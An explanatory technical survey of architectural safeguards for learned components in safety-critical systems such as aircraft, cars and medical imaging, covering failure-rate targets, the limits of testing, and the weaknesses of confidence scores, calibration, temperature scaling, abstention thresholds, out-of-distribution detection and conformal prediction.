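# Architectural safeguards for components with probabilistic outputs: limiting authority and independent validation

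## Learned components and what critical systems demand

Architectural safeguards are design features, such as a boiler's relief valve or a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown, that keep the errors of one part of a system from causing harm. Safeguards have new importance because engineers now put learned components into critical systems such as aircraft, cars, hospital equipment and power plants, where a malfunction can kill people or cause large-scale damage. A learned component is one whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. Its outputs are estimates, and some of them are wrong. Examples include the neural network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images and the language model inside a software agent.

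### How a learned component goes wrong

Engineers of conventional software write a specification of what the program must do, write code to meet it, and check the code against it. Following standard usage, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a failure as a departure from a system's specified or expected behaviour, and a fault as the cause of a failure, such as a broken part or a design mistake. When conventional software fails, engineers can usually find the fault and remove it.

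A learned component has no such document. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters to reduce a measure of error on a set of examples, which stand in for the specification. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies report, points out that these examples are always incomplete, since nobody can collect data for every combination of camera image and laser scan. Designers rely on a kind of smoothness to fill the gaps, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs, but nothing guarantees that it will. The report mentions a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Test photographs that also showed bears in snow would not have exposed this flaw.

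A learned component can be wrong even when nothing has malfunctioned. It can label a person as a vehicle while the processor works, the code runs as written, and the parameters have the values set in training. Often there is no fault to repair in the ordinary sense, and improving the component means reducing its error rate.

The error rate can also change when the data a component receives in use differ from the data engineers used to fit or test it, which is called distribution shift. The National Academies committee gives the example of a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used in a hospital with many veterans or rural patients. Training tends to favor accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones, so errors rise when cases that were rare in training become common.

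Unstable perception contributed to a fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018. The sensors of an Uber self-driving car picked up a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's account of the accident record, the software then classified her in turn as a vehicle, "other", a vehicle, a bicycle, unknown and a bicycle. The object tracker never established a trajectory for her. The car combined data from its cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) by a particularly poor method, so the design was at fault as well as the perception. Better methods have since replaced it, but Bloomfield and Rushby write that nobody yet knows how to provide assurance for their behaviour.

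Conventional systems can also fail when every part works, because the parts interact in unforeseen ways or the requirements were wrong. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. The accidents trace back to the requirements, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the likelihood and consequences of a fault in a single sensor. Aviation therefore performs best at checking the implementation against the written requirements, the step that a learned component undermines.

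### The failure rates that society expects

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm. In an example from the textbook chapter *Safety*, a delivery robot that moves too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians is in a hazardous state even if it hits nobody. Engineers express how often a system fails in one of two ways. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour of operation, and suits functions that run continuously, such as flight control. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a function fails when it is needed, and suits functions that are needed only occasionally. A reactor shutdown system that fails on one demand in 1,000 and faces one demand every ten years will fail to shut down the reactor about once in 10,000 years.

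Either figure holds only within an operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as place, weather and speed, in which a system is permitted to operate. The figure then becomes a claim in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument breaks a top claim into smaller claims until each one rests on something engineers have measured, analysed or observed.

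Civil aviation has the best-known targets. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would result in multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. The average probability of such a condition must be on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour or less. For less severe conditions, the limits are about 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁵ for major ones. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, so a learned component that could bring down an aircraft by itself would break this rule however low its error rate.

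One of the two justifications for the figure of 10⁻⁹ is historical and appears in an older European advisory text, *AMJ 25.1309*. Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. It seemed reasonable to ask that new designs do no worse, which gives 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. Regulators then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100 gives 10⁻⁹ for each condition, as the International Federation of Airworthiness explains.

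Bloomfield and Rushby derive the same number from the size of the fleet. The FAA wants a catastrophic condition to be so rare that it is not expected to occur during the operational life of all airplanes of one type. Together, the airplanes of a modern type make some 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, so the rate has to be around 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

These targets reflect what people will tolerate, and they vary with the use. The UK's Military Aviation Authority accepts a higher risk than civil aviation does. Its *RA1230* allows a one in a million (10⁻⁶) probability per flying hour of losing a military aircraft to any technical fault. That figure covers the whole aircraft, so the nearest civil comparison is the 10⁻⁷ for all systems.

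Cars have no equally settled figure. Human drivers in the United States have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. A self-driving car ten times safer, averaging 30 miles per hour, would have about 3 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per hour, which Bloomfield and Rushby round to 10⁻⁷. They doubt that the public would accept that rate. Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the present total, would be a disaster. If cars must be 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers, they need to be at least as reliable as airliners.

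### Why testing cannot get there

Engineers can run a system and count its failures to check whether it meets such a target. If they see no failures in n hours and have no other information, the chance of another n hours without failure is only about even, as Bloomfield and Rushby note.

If we initially favor no failure rate over another, we weight each rate λ by e^(−nλ), the probability that it would produce n failure-free hours. Averaging over the weighted rates gives a probability of n/(n + m) for a further m hours without failure, or one half when m equals n.

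To justify even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without a catastrophe, testers must first run it for about a billion hours without one, which would take roughly 115,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still need more than a century. If a company tested for as long as it could afford, say a million hours, and saw no catastrophe, the result would support only about a one in a thousand chance that the next billion hours would also pass without one.

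The arithmetic also overstates what testing can show, because it assumes that engineers draw test cases at random from real patterns of use, that they judge every outcome correctly, and that the future resembles the past. Distribution shift breaks the last assumption. Updating a learned component arguably restarts the count too, because the new parameters define a component that nobody has tested.

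Aircraft makers get round the problem by supplying the "other information". They examine the design until they have good reason to believe that it contains few or no faults, and a feasible amount of testing then provides the remaining confidence. Statistical methods can estimate how much testing this prior confidence saves. But the confidence comes from understanding how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby judge to be out of reach for learned components at present. They acknowledge progress in linking learned concepts to clusters of artificial neurons, but consider it still some way short of what assurance needs.

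### How reliable learned components are now

The National Academies committee notes that an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, while current standards for critical software support failure rates below 10⁻⁹. It calls this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The committee's chair, the engineer George Pappas, made a similar comparison in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), saying that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy.

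The two figures have different units, so comparing them needs some care. An ImageNet error is one wrong label on one image, not a catastrophe. A hypothetical detector that reads ten images a second and errs on one in 10,000 makes between three and four errors an hour, most of which the next image corrects. The dangerous errors are those that persist because the scene itself is hard, and an average error rate gives little information about them. Thomas Dietterich, another member of the committee, told Frueh that machine learning has generally focused on average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case.

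Recent evidence on language models supports the distinction. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

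AI systems do not seem to lack general ability. Kelly and colleagues note that such systems have also won gold-medal results at the world finals of a programming contest and made formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem. The exam scores do not estimate the error rate of any deployed product, because the team kept only questions that at least one of five models had already failed, which overrepresents weak spots, and because a language model answering a question is not a car's pedestrian detector. The finding that does apply to critical systems is that a model can score highly on single tries and still fail the same easy task a moment later. A critical system repeats its tasks many times, so the consistent score is more relevant, and it is about eight orders of magnitude away from the aviation figure.

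### Making the component trustworthy, or guarding it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two strategies for building a critical system around such a component. The trustworthiness strategy aims to make the component itself worthy of trust through careful training, testing and restriction of its behaviour. The dependability strategy relies on the component as little as possible and surrounds it with simpler parts that catch its errors.

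The case for trustworthiness is strongest where a system has to perceive an open environment. A guard that must detect a person in the road needs a model of the road, and conventional software can build only a crude one. Automatic emergency braking is the usual example of a simple guard. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current versions were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at intersections. A better detector would detect hazards earlier, allowing a gentler response than braking hard, and would improve every decision that depends on it.

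The National Academies committee concludes that engineers must redesign learned components to hold verified levels of accuracy throughout their operating domain. One way towards this is to collect training data scenario by scenario, so that a component cannot gain accuracy in common situations by making more errors in rare ones. The most ambitious proposal, "Guaranteed Safe AI", would check an AI system against a formal safety specification and an explicit model of the world. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it speculative and object that it covers three of the eight steps of traditional safety engineering and omits hazard analysis, one of the most failure-prone. A more basic difficulty with the whole strategy is that somebody still has to show that the improved component is good enough, and the calculation of how much testing that requires does not change.

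A safe system can contain unreliable parts. The chapter *Safety* illustrates this with an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas in time prevents the explosion even if the walls are thin.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft with a learned pilot that is safe as long as it stays within a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft reaches the boundary, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Engineers can verify both systems by established methods, so they can show that the aircraft stays inside its airspace while assuming almost nothing about the learned pilot. They can then retrain or replace the pilot without rebuilding that part of the safety argument.

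Guards add parts that can fail, raise false alarms, and can create new dangers by intervening abruptly. Their main limit, which is also the argument for trustworthiness, is that they cannot check what they cannot detect. Where conventional sensors can detect the hazard, as with the airspace boundary, the dependability strategy looks clearly stronger. On a city street, these sensors can detect only some of the hazards, so designers have to rely to some degree on learned perception.

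Real systems therefore mix the two. Bloomfield and Rushby place designs on a spectrum according to how much the assurance case relies on the quality of the learned component. They prefer layers, in which a guard may use some learned perception as long as a simpler guard backs it up, with conventionally engineered parts at the bottom.

### A guarded system in outline

A self-driving car on city streets, for example, might use a learned detector to find pedestrians in its camera images. The main hazard is that the car will be moving too fast to stop for a person the detector has missed.

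The designers can first limit the detector's authority, the set of actions it can cause without confirmation from a person or another part of the system. They might let a detection slow the car at once, but not let the absence of one raise its speed above a fixed cap. A checker accepts or rejects individual outputs before the car uses them, for instance by comparing the detector's report of a clear road with lidar measurements. A monitor watches the system while it runs and takes control from the learned component when a condition is met, such as an obstacle inside the car's stopping distance. Control then passes to a fallback, a simpler, verified function that in this car might only brake on a radar signal. The car also needs a safe state, a condition it can enter and hold after a failure with acceptably low risk, such as standing at the kerb with its warning lights on. Throughout, it records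 the detector's outputs and the other parts' actions, so that engineers can compare the assurance case with events on the road.

The detector also gives each pedestrian it finds a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 estimating the probability that the detection is correct. If the scores were calibrated, so that detections with a score of 0.9 were correct nine times in ten, a designer might be tempted to use them to decide when to brake and leave out some of the other parts.

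## Why a confidence score is a weak ground for trust

Whether the car's designers can safely use the detector's scores this way depends on how the detector produces them. The learned component produces both the score and the label, so the score can be wrong for the same reasons as the label.

### Where the scores come from

A classifier is a component that picks one label from a fixed list. It first computes a raw number for each label, the logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits z₁, z₂, …, zₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

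pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

If the logits for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle" are 2, 1 and 0, the scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier reports a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.67. These scores only compare the listed labels with one another, although they look like probabilities. A deer in the road also gets a score for each of the three labels, and one of those scores can be high. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), a paper on software that finds medical terms in clinical text, notes that the top score sometimes reaches exactly 1.0 for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so those inputs can't be ranked by score.

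An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds and gives the box a score, usually a logit mapped to the range from 0 to 1. It then discards boxes that score below a cut-off, so a pedestrian it misses has no score in its output. Even perfect scores would therefore give no warning of a missed pedestrian, which is the main hazard for a self-driving car.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes several signals from a language model that someone could read as confidence. One is the probability of its text. The model computes a probability for each token, which is a word or piece of a word, and multiplying these gives a probability for the whole answer. For an answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.98 each, the product is 0.67. Because the product falls as answers get longer, engineers often take the geometric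 mean per token instead, which here is 0.98. Someone could read either number as the model's confidence in the same answer. But users and other software usually see only the text, so many of them rely on stated confidence, which is the number the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.

A model produces its confidence score in the same way as the rest of its text, and things other than correctness affect it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense, 2026) reports that, in tests of six models on three benchmarks, models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers that appeared to come from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models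 answered questions, reported their confidence, and then decided whether to commit the answer to a user or abstain. Their reported confidence tracked that decision more closely than it tracked whether the answer was correct.

### What calibration promises

In symbols, a component is calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

P(the output is right | its score is p) = p

Calibration is defined over a population of cases, not for a single output. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

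The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An engineer sorts N outputs into bins by score, often ten or fifteen bins of equal width, and compares the accuracy in each bin with the average score there:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − average scoreₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of outputs in bin m. Suppose one bin holds 600 outputs with an average score of 0.95, of which 540 are correct (0.90), and another holds 400 outputs with an average score of 0.65, of which 280 are correct (0.70). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. Over all 1,000 outputs the average score is 0.83 and the accuracy is 0.82, so comparing only these two averages would miss most of the miscalibration.

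The ECE depends on the choice of bins, and a component that is right 82% of the time could bring it to zero by giving every output a score of 0.82, even though those scores could not distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. A component gets its best expected Brier score only by reporting the true probabilities. A third measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It depends only on the order of the scores, not their size, and this distinction matters for deciding how to use them.

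### Errors that calibration allows

Suppose the car's detector makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, each with a score of 0.999. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, one decision in 1,000 is wrong, or 36 an hour. Most of these errors will do no harm, but even if only one in a million led to a catastrophe, the rate would be 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 36,000 times the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹.

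Requiring a higher score is also impractical, because someone would have to check that such scores are calibrated. If every error were dangerous, meeting the limit would take an error probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per decision, which means a score with thirteen nines after the decimal point. As a rule of thumb, seeing no errors in n cases supports, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 3/n. Checking a score of 0.999 therefore takes about 3,000 error-free cases with that score, and checking the thirteen nines would take about 10¹⁴. Testing is already impractical for establishing very low failure rates because it needs too many cases.

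A score can also be correct on average but wrong under particular conditions. Suppose that outputs with a score of 0.99 are wrong in 0.5% of cases by day and 10.5% of cases by night, and that 95% of cases occur by day. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1%, which matches the score, so the score will pass a calibration test. But at night about one output in ten is wrong, rather than the one in 100 that the score implies, and the 5% of cases that occur at night produce more than half of all errors.

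The same example shows how distribution shift undoes calibration. If a delivery company buys the car and does half of its driving after dark, the error rate among outputs with a score of 0.99 rises to 5.5%. The component is the same and its tests covered every kind of scene it now meets, but the proportions of those scenes have changed.

Other shifts involve more than changed proportions. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish changes that leave the correct label the same, such as images from a different machine, from the appearance of things the component has no label for, such as the deer. Engineers can guard against changed proportions by measuring calibration separately for day and night, but this covers only the divisions they have thought of, and each division needs its own few thousand cases.

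### How far off the scores of language models are

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models to answer questions and state the probability that each answer was right. The six question sets included trivia, science questions, logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and a set of ready-made answers, about half of them false. They preregistered their main analyses. Across all the sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

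The average hides the hard-easy effect, a pattern also seen in people, who tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to isolate this effect. The test gives the model a person's sex and minimum age, and the model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from US actuarial tables. The models stated 34% on average for the one-year margin, when the real probability was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year margin, when it was 92%. Their confidence rose too little as the task got easier, as one would expect if stated confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy.

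Confidence scores are difficult to correct. Subtracting nine points from every score would not work, because the size and even the direction of the error depend on the model and the task. On the logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 70B gave 90% confidence and was right 38% of the time, while GPT-o3 gave 82% and was right 97% of the time. A system that uses a score usually has no way to determine whether the current question is one of the hard ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on LifeEval than the others. They also gave their confidence in finer steps, whereas the chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their LifeEval answers.

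The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the nine-point gap is weak evidence about current models. The team also kept only questions on which every model gave a usable answer, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. It dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". Those replies expressed doubt most plainly, but there were too few to change the overall result.

Results for newer models are better but uneven. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, where lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence earns 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, about level with the one human volunteer at 0.105. The best models tended to be underconfident, particularly on questions that nobody could answer without having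 been there, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a given day. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was among the newest and had the worst score, 0.367.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) later tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and other models on reading values off charts. Gemini's stated confidence averaged 98%, but it answered only 84% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.6-sol also averaged 98% and was right on 97%, so its error rate was less than a fifth of Gemini's at the same stated confidence. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 89% and was right on 97%. These figures are rough because the test covers only 34 underlying questions, each in three variants. Still, Gemini was among the best calibrated models on one set of questions and clearly overconfident on another. A designer who wants to know how a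 model's scores behave on a particular task will have to measure it, and developers offer little help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the technical reports of nine recent model families.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

The standard correction for miscalibrated scores is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before applying the softmax function. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) describes choosing the T that makes the correct labels of a held-out data set most probable, which means minimising the average of −log p over those labels. A T above 1 flattens the scores and a T below 1 sharpens them. With the logits 2, 1 and 0, the top score of 0.67 becomes 0.51 at T = 2 and 0.87 at T = 0.5. The order of the labels stays the same, so the component makes the same errors as before.

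Temperature scaling takes little compute and needs no retraining, but it assumes that the held-out data resemble the data in use. It also applies the same temperature to every scene, so a day scene and a night scene that produce the same logits get the same score, even if their real error rates are very different.

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, tested whether the correction still works when a model moves to another hospital system. They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on 191,027 chest X-rays from the CheXpert data set to detect pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). They fitted a temperature for each model and condition on 202 other CheXpert images, then applied the models to about 1,800 images from a different source, MIMIC-CXR, without refitting the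 temperatures.

| Model and condition | Fitted T | ECE at the new source, before → after scaling | Average confidence on errors, before → after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.805 | 0.022 → 0.028 | 0.833 → 0.864 |
| ResNet-50, pleural effusion | 0.746 | 0.181 → 0.181 | 0.721 → 0.764 |
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.820 | 0.049 → 0.046 | 0.791 → 0.819 |
| DenseNet-121, pleural effusion | 0.764 | 0.100 → 0.105 | 0.702 → 0.741 |

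In all four settings, the models became more confident on the cases they got wrong, while the expected calibration error (ECE) barely changed. Someone who looked only at the ECE would have concluded that the correction was harmless.

The score of four out of four is less striking than it sounds, because all the fitted temperatures are below 1. For a yes-or-no output, a temperature below 1 moves every score away from 0.5, whether the output is right or wrong, so confidence on errors was bound to rise. The experiment does show that fitting at the source hospital sharpened the scores, and that the sharper scores brought no consistent benefit at the second hospital. The fitting set had only 202 images, which would include about seven pneumothorax cases at the 3.5% rate that Zhang and colleagues report for CheXpert, so a larger set might have given different temperatures. The study covers one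 pair of data sets, and software labelled the images from the second hospital, so some of the "errors" may be labelling mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues also examined which parts of the images influenced the models most. DenseNet-121 focused on the upper right lung in 15 of 18 confident and correct detections of pneumothorax, and in all eight of its confident false alarms. They suggest that CheXpert contains many cases caused by medical procedures on the right side, so the model learned a location instead of a disease. Temperature scaling cannot fix this, because the model does not distinguish the false alarms from the true detections.

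Temperature scaling also assumes that each case has one certain label. Doctors often disagree about an image, and data sets usually settle the matter by majority vote. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, constructed an artificial data set with a cluster of cases on which 70% of annotators choose one label and 30% another. After the vote, every case in the cluster carries the majority label. Scaling on these labels cut the ECE from 3.3% to 1.1% measured against the votes, but raised it from 6.3% to 9.6% measured against the labels that individual annotators would give. Dogah, using real annotators, found the same kind of gap in all nine combinations of model and data set that he tried, though it was small for photographs of everyday objects and much larger for ambiguous sentences. The remedy is to keep the individual judgments and fit to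 them, but this requires several experts to label each case, which is expensive in medicine.

### Refusing low-score cases

A designer can also leave the scores unchanged and have the component act only when its score reaches a threshold, abstaining otherwise. Raising the threshold should lower both coverage, the share of all cases in which the component acts, and selective risk, the share of those cases in which it is wrong.

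The confidence threshold for answering rather than abstaining depends on how harmful an error is. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −λ, and an abstention 0. A component with a probability c of being right gains c − (1 − c)λ on average by answering, which is positive only if c is above λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is 0.5 for λ = 1, 0.99 for λ = 100, and 0.999999 for λ = 1,000,000. So the more harmful an error is, the further the threshold moves into the range where hardly anyone has enough data to check whether the scores are calibrated.

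In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested confidence thresholds on the language model Qwen3-14B using factual questions, averaging results over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. When the prompt stated the threshold and let the model decide whether to answer, it answered 79% of TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those wrong. A separate filter, calibrated on other TriviaQA questions, released answers to only 20% of the questions, and 23% of those answers were wrong. The best method, a second model trained to recognise the first one's mistakes, released answers to 31%, of which 14.5% were wrong.

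The team then applied the same filters to NQ-Open, a different set of questions, without recalibrating. The best filter released 9.5% of the answers, and 43% of those were wrong. At the threshold of 0.65, more than 65% of released answers should have been right, but only 54% were. Under the team's scoring rule, which penalized errors in line with the threshold, the system would have scored higher by never answering.

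Part of this is due to the automatic marking, which rejected valid answers with unexpected wording. A human review of 150 responses found 40 such cases. Correcting them brought the best filter on NQ-Open roughly level with never answering, which is still a poor result for a filter that had clearly helped on the first set.

A threshold is also weak if the component is allowed to retry after a refusal, because a wrong output may pass on a later attempt.

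### Whether models abstain by themselves

Telling a language-model agent how heavily errors count may not replace an external threshold, because the model may not hold back when it is unsure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with a prompt that gave one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models answered almost every question, even at penalties where the formula above calls for abstaining on most of them. Their stated confidence did not change with the penalty either. Explicitly instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

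Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' own decisions and applied the threshold λ/(1 + λ) to their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this improved the average result of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. On a scale that divides the points by 1 + λ, Gemini 3 Flash went from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to almost zero. The stated confidence evidently contained information that the models had not used in their decisions. But all ten results stayed below zero, the result of abstaining every time, because the stated confidence was too high and the rule accepted too many wrong answers.

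The test used mostly small or older models and, for Humanity's Last Exam, only 128 questions at each penalty. Other work gives more favourable results. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, a Google model, abstained when its confidence was low, and abstained more when the prompt named a higher threshold. Without such an instruction, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a confidence of 39%. By the formula above, that would be the right threshold if the penalty for a wrong answer were only about 0.6 times the reward for a right one. Such a model can make some use of its confidence, but by default it answers far too readily for a setting in which errors are serious. Where the threshold matters, ordinary code outside the model should enforce it, because code can apply it every time.

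### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The remedies so far all fail when the data change, so an obvious addition is a detector for inputs that differ from the training data. If it flags an input, the system disregards the score. One family of methods uses the classifier's own uncertainty and treats an input as unfamiliar if its highest softmax score is low. Another measures how far the input's features, the internal numbers from which the classifier computes its logits, lie from those of the training examples.

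Li and colleagues argue that neither confidence nor feature distance establishes whether an input is unlike the training data. Low confidence means that the classifier does not clearly favor one label, which also happens with a blurred image of a familiar object. A large feature distance means that the input differs from the training data in the features the classifier learned to use. A classifier trained on cats and dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an airplane. If an airplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it as one of them.

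One experiment tested whether the distance between features could pick out dogs shown to a classifier that had seen only airplanes, cats and trucks. The AUROC, here the chance that the method rates a dog as less familiar than one of the known kinds, was 0.537, when guessing gives 0.5. The dogs' features overlapped with those of the cats. In a larger experiment on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, dropping irrelevant features raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the features worth keeping differed for each kind of unfamiliar image, and an engineer cannot choose them without knowing in advance what the system will meet. Larger models, groups of models and training on sample outliers did not remove the problem.

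These methods do reasonably well on some benchmarks, and a designer has good reason to include one as an extra alarm, for instance to catch a camera that sends a black image. But the absence of an alarm does not show that an input is familiar. The night-time pedestrian in the earlier example would probably raise no alarm, since the test data already included night scenes.

### Conformal prediction

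Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct one. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common version, which leaves the trained model unchanged and needs only a separate calibration set of labelled cases.

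In a simple form of conformal prediction, the engineer records, for each of n calibration cases, 1 minus the score that the model gave to the correct label. This number is large when the model did badly. The engineer then chooses a tolerated miss rate α, such as 0.1, and sets the threshold to the k-th smallest recorded number, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For a new case, the system outputs every label for which 1 minus the score is no larger than the threshold. The output may be {pedestrian} for a clear image and {pedestrian, cyclist} for a murky one.

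The guarantee is that

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the cases is the same in any order. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) gives the formal definition. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, its number is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. The chance that it is among the k smallest is then at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The proof assumes nothing about the model's quality, so a bad model still reaches 90% coverage, but it does so by producing large sets.

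This guarantee is stronger than anything the other remedies offer. Engineers can apply the same reasoning to other quantities, such as the deadline by which a fallback must take over. Its most basic limit, though, is the number of calibration cases it requires. The rank k cannot exceed n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. A miss rate of 0.1 needs nine calibration cases, a miss rate of 0.001 needs 999, and one of 10⁻⁹ needs about a billion. With fewer cases, only the set containing every label satisfies the guarantee.

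The guarantee is also an average over cases. If 5% of cases occur at night, a set with 90% coverage could contain the right label 91.5% of the time by day but only 61.5% of the time at night. Engineers would prefer a guarantee for each input, but *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), a paper on the theory of prediction, notes that no method can give one without producing sets too large to be useful.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, so a clinic that calibrates once and uses the result for years may get lower coverage than the guarantee states. Kladny and colleagues trained a model to recognise nine types of tissue in colon images and calibrated it for 90% coverage many times, each time with fresh data. With ten calibration cases, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. This is close to what theory predicts, because with n = 10 and α = 0.1 the cut-off is the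 worst of the ten cases, and the chance that all ten come from the easiest 85% is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20. With 200 calibration cases, the shortfalls disappeared.

Exchangeability is the assumption that critical systems are least able to guarantee. Using the system in a new hospital or a new season breaks it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on a rival method, warns that coverage can collapse when the mix of inputs changes, even if the relation between input and label stays the same. The car that starts to work at night faces this kind of change. Conformal prediction therefore turns a vague score into a precise guarantee for conditions like those of the calibration data, but a designer still needs some other reason to believe that present conditions are similar.

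### Which uses are sound

Defenders of confidence scores can reply that a score doesn't have to be calibrated to be useful, as long as right outputs tend to score higher than wrong ones. If two models are both right 90% of the time but only one tends to give its errors lower scores than its right outputs, that model is better.

The evidence supports using confidence scores to rank answers. In experiments by Terven and colleagues, the best filter had an AUROC of 0.85 on the questions the team had calibrated it for and 0.79 on the other collection, where its threshold had failed. The ranking of the scores held up much better than their absolute values. Michael and colleagues also found a strong positive relation between stated confidence and accuracy, although their models were overconfident.

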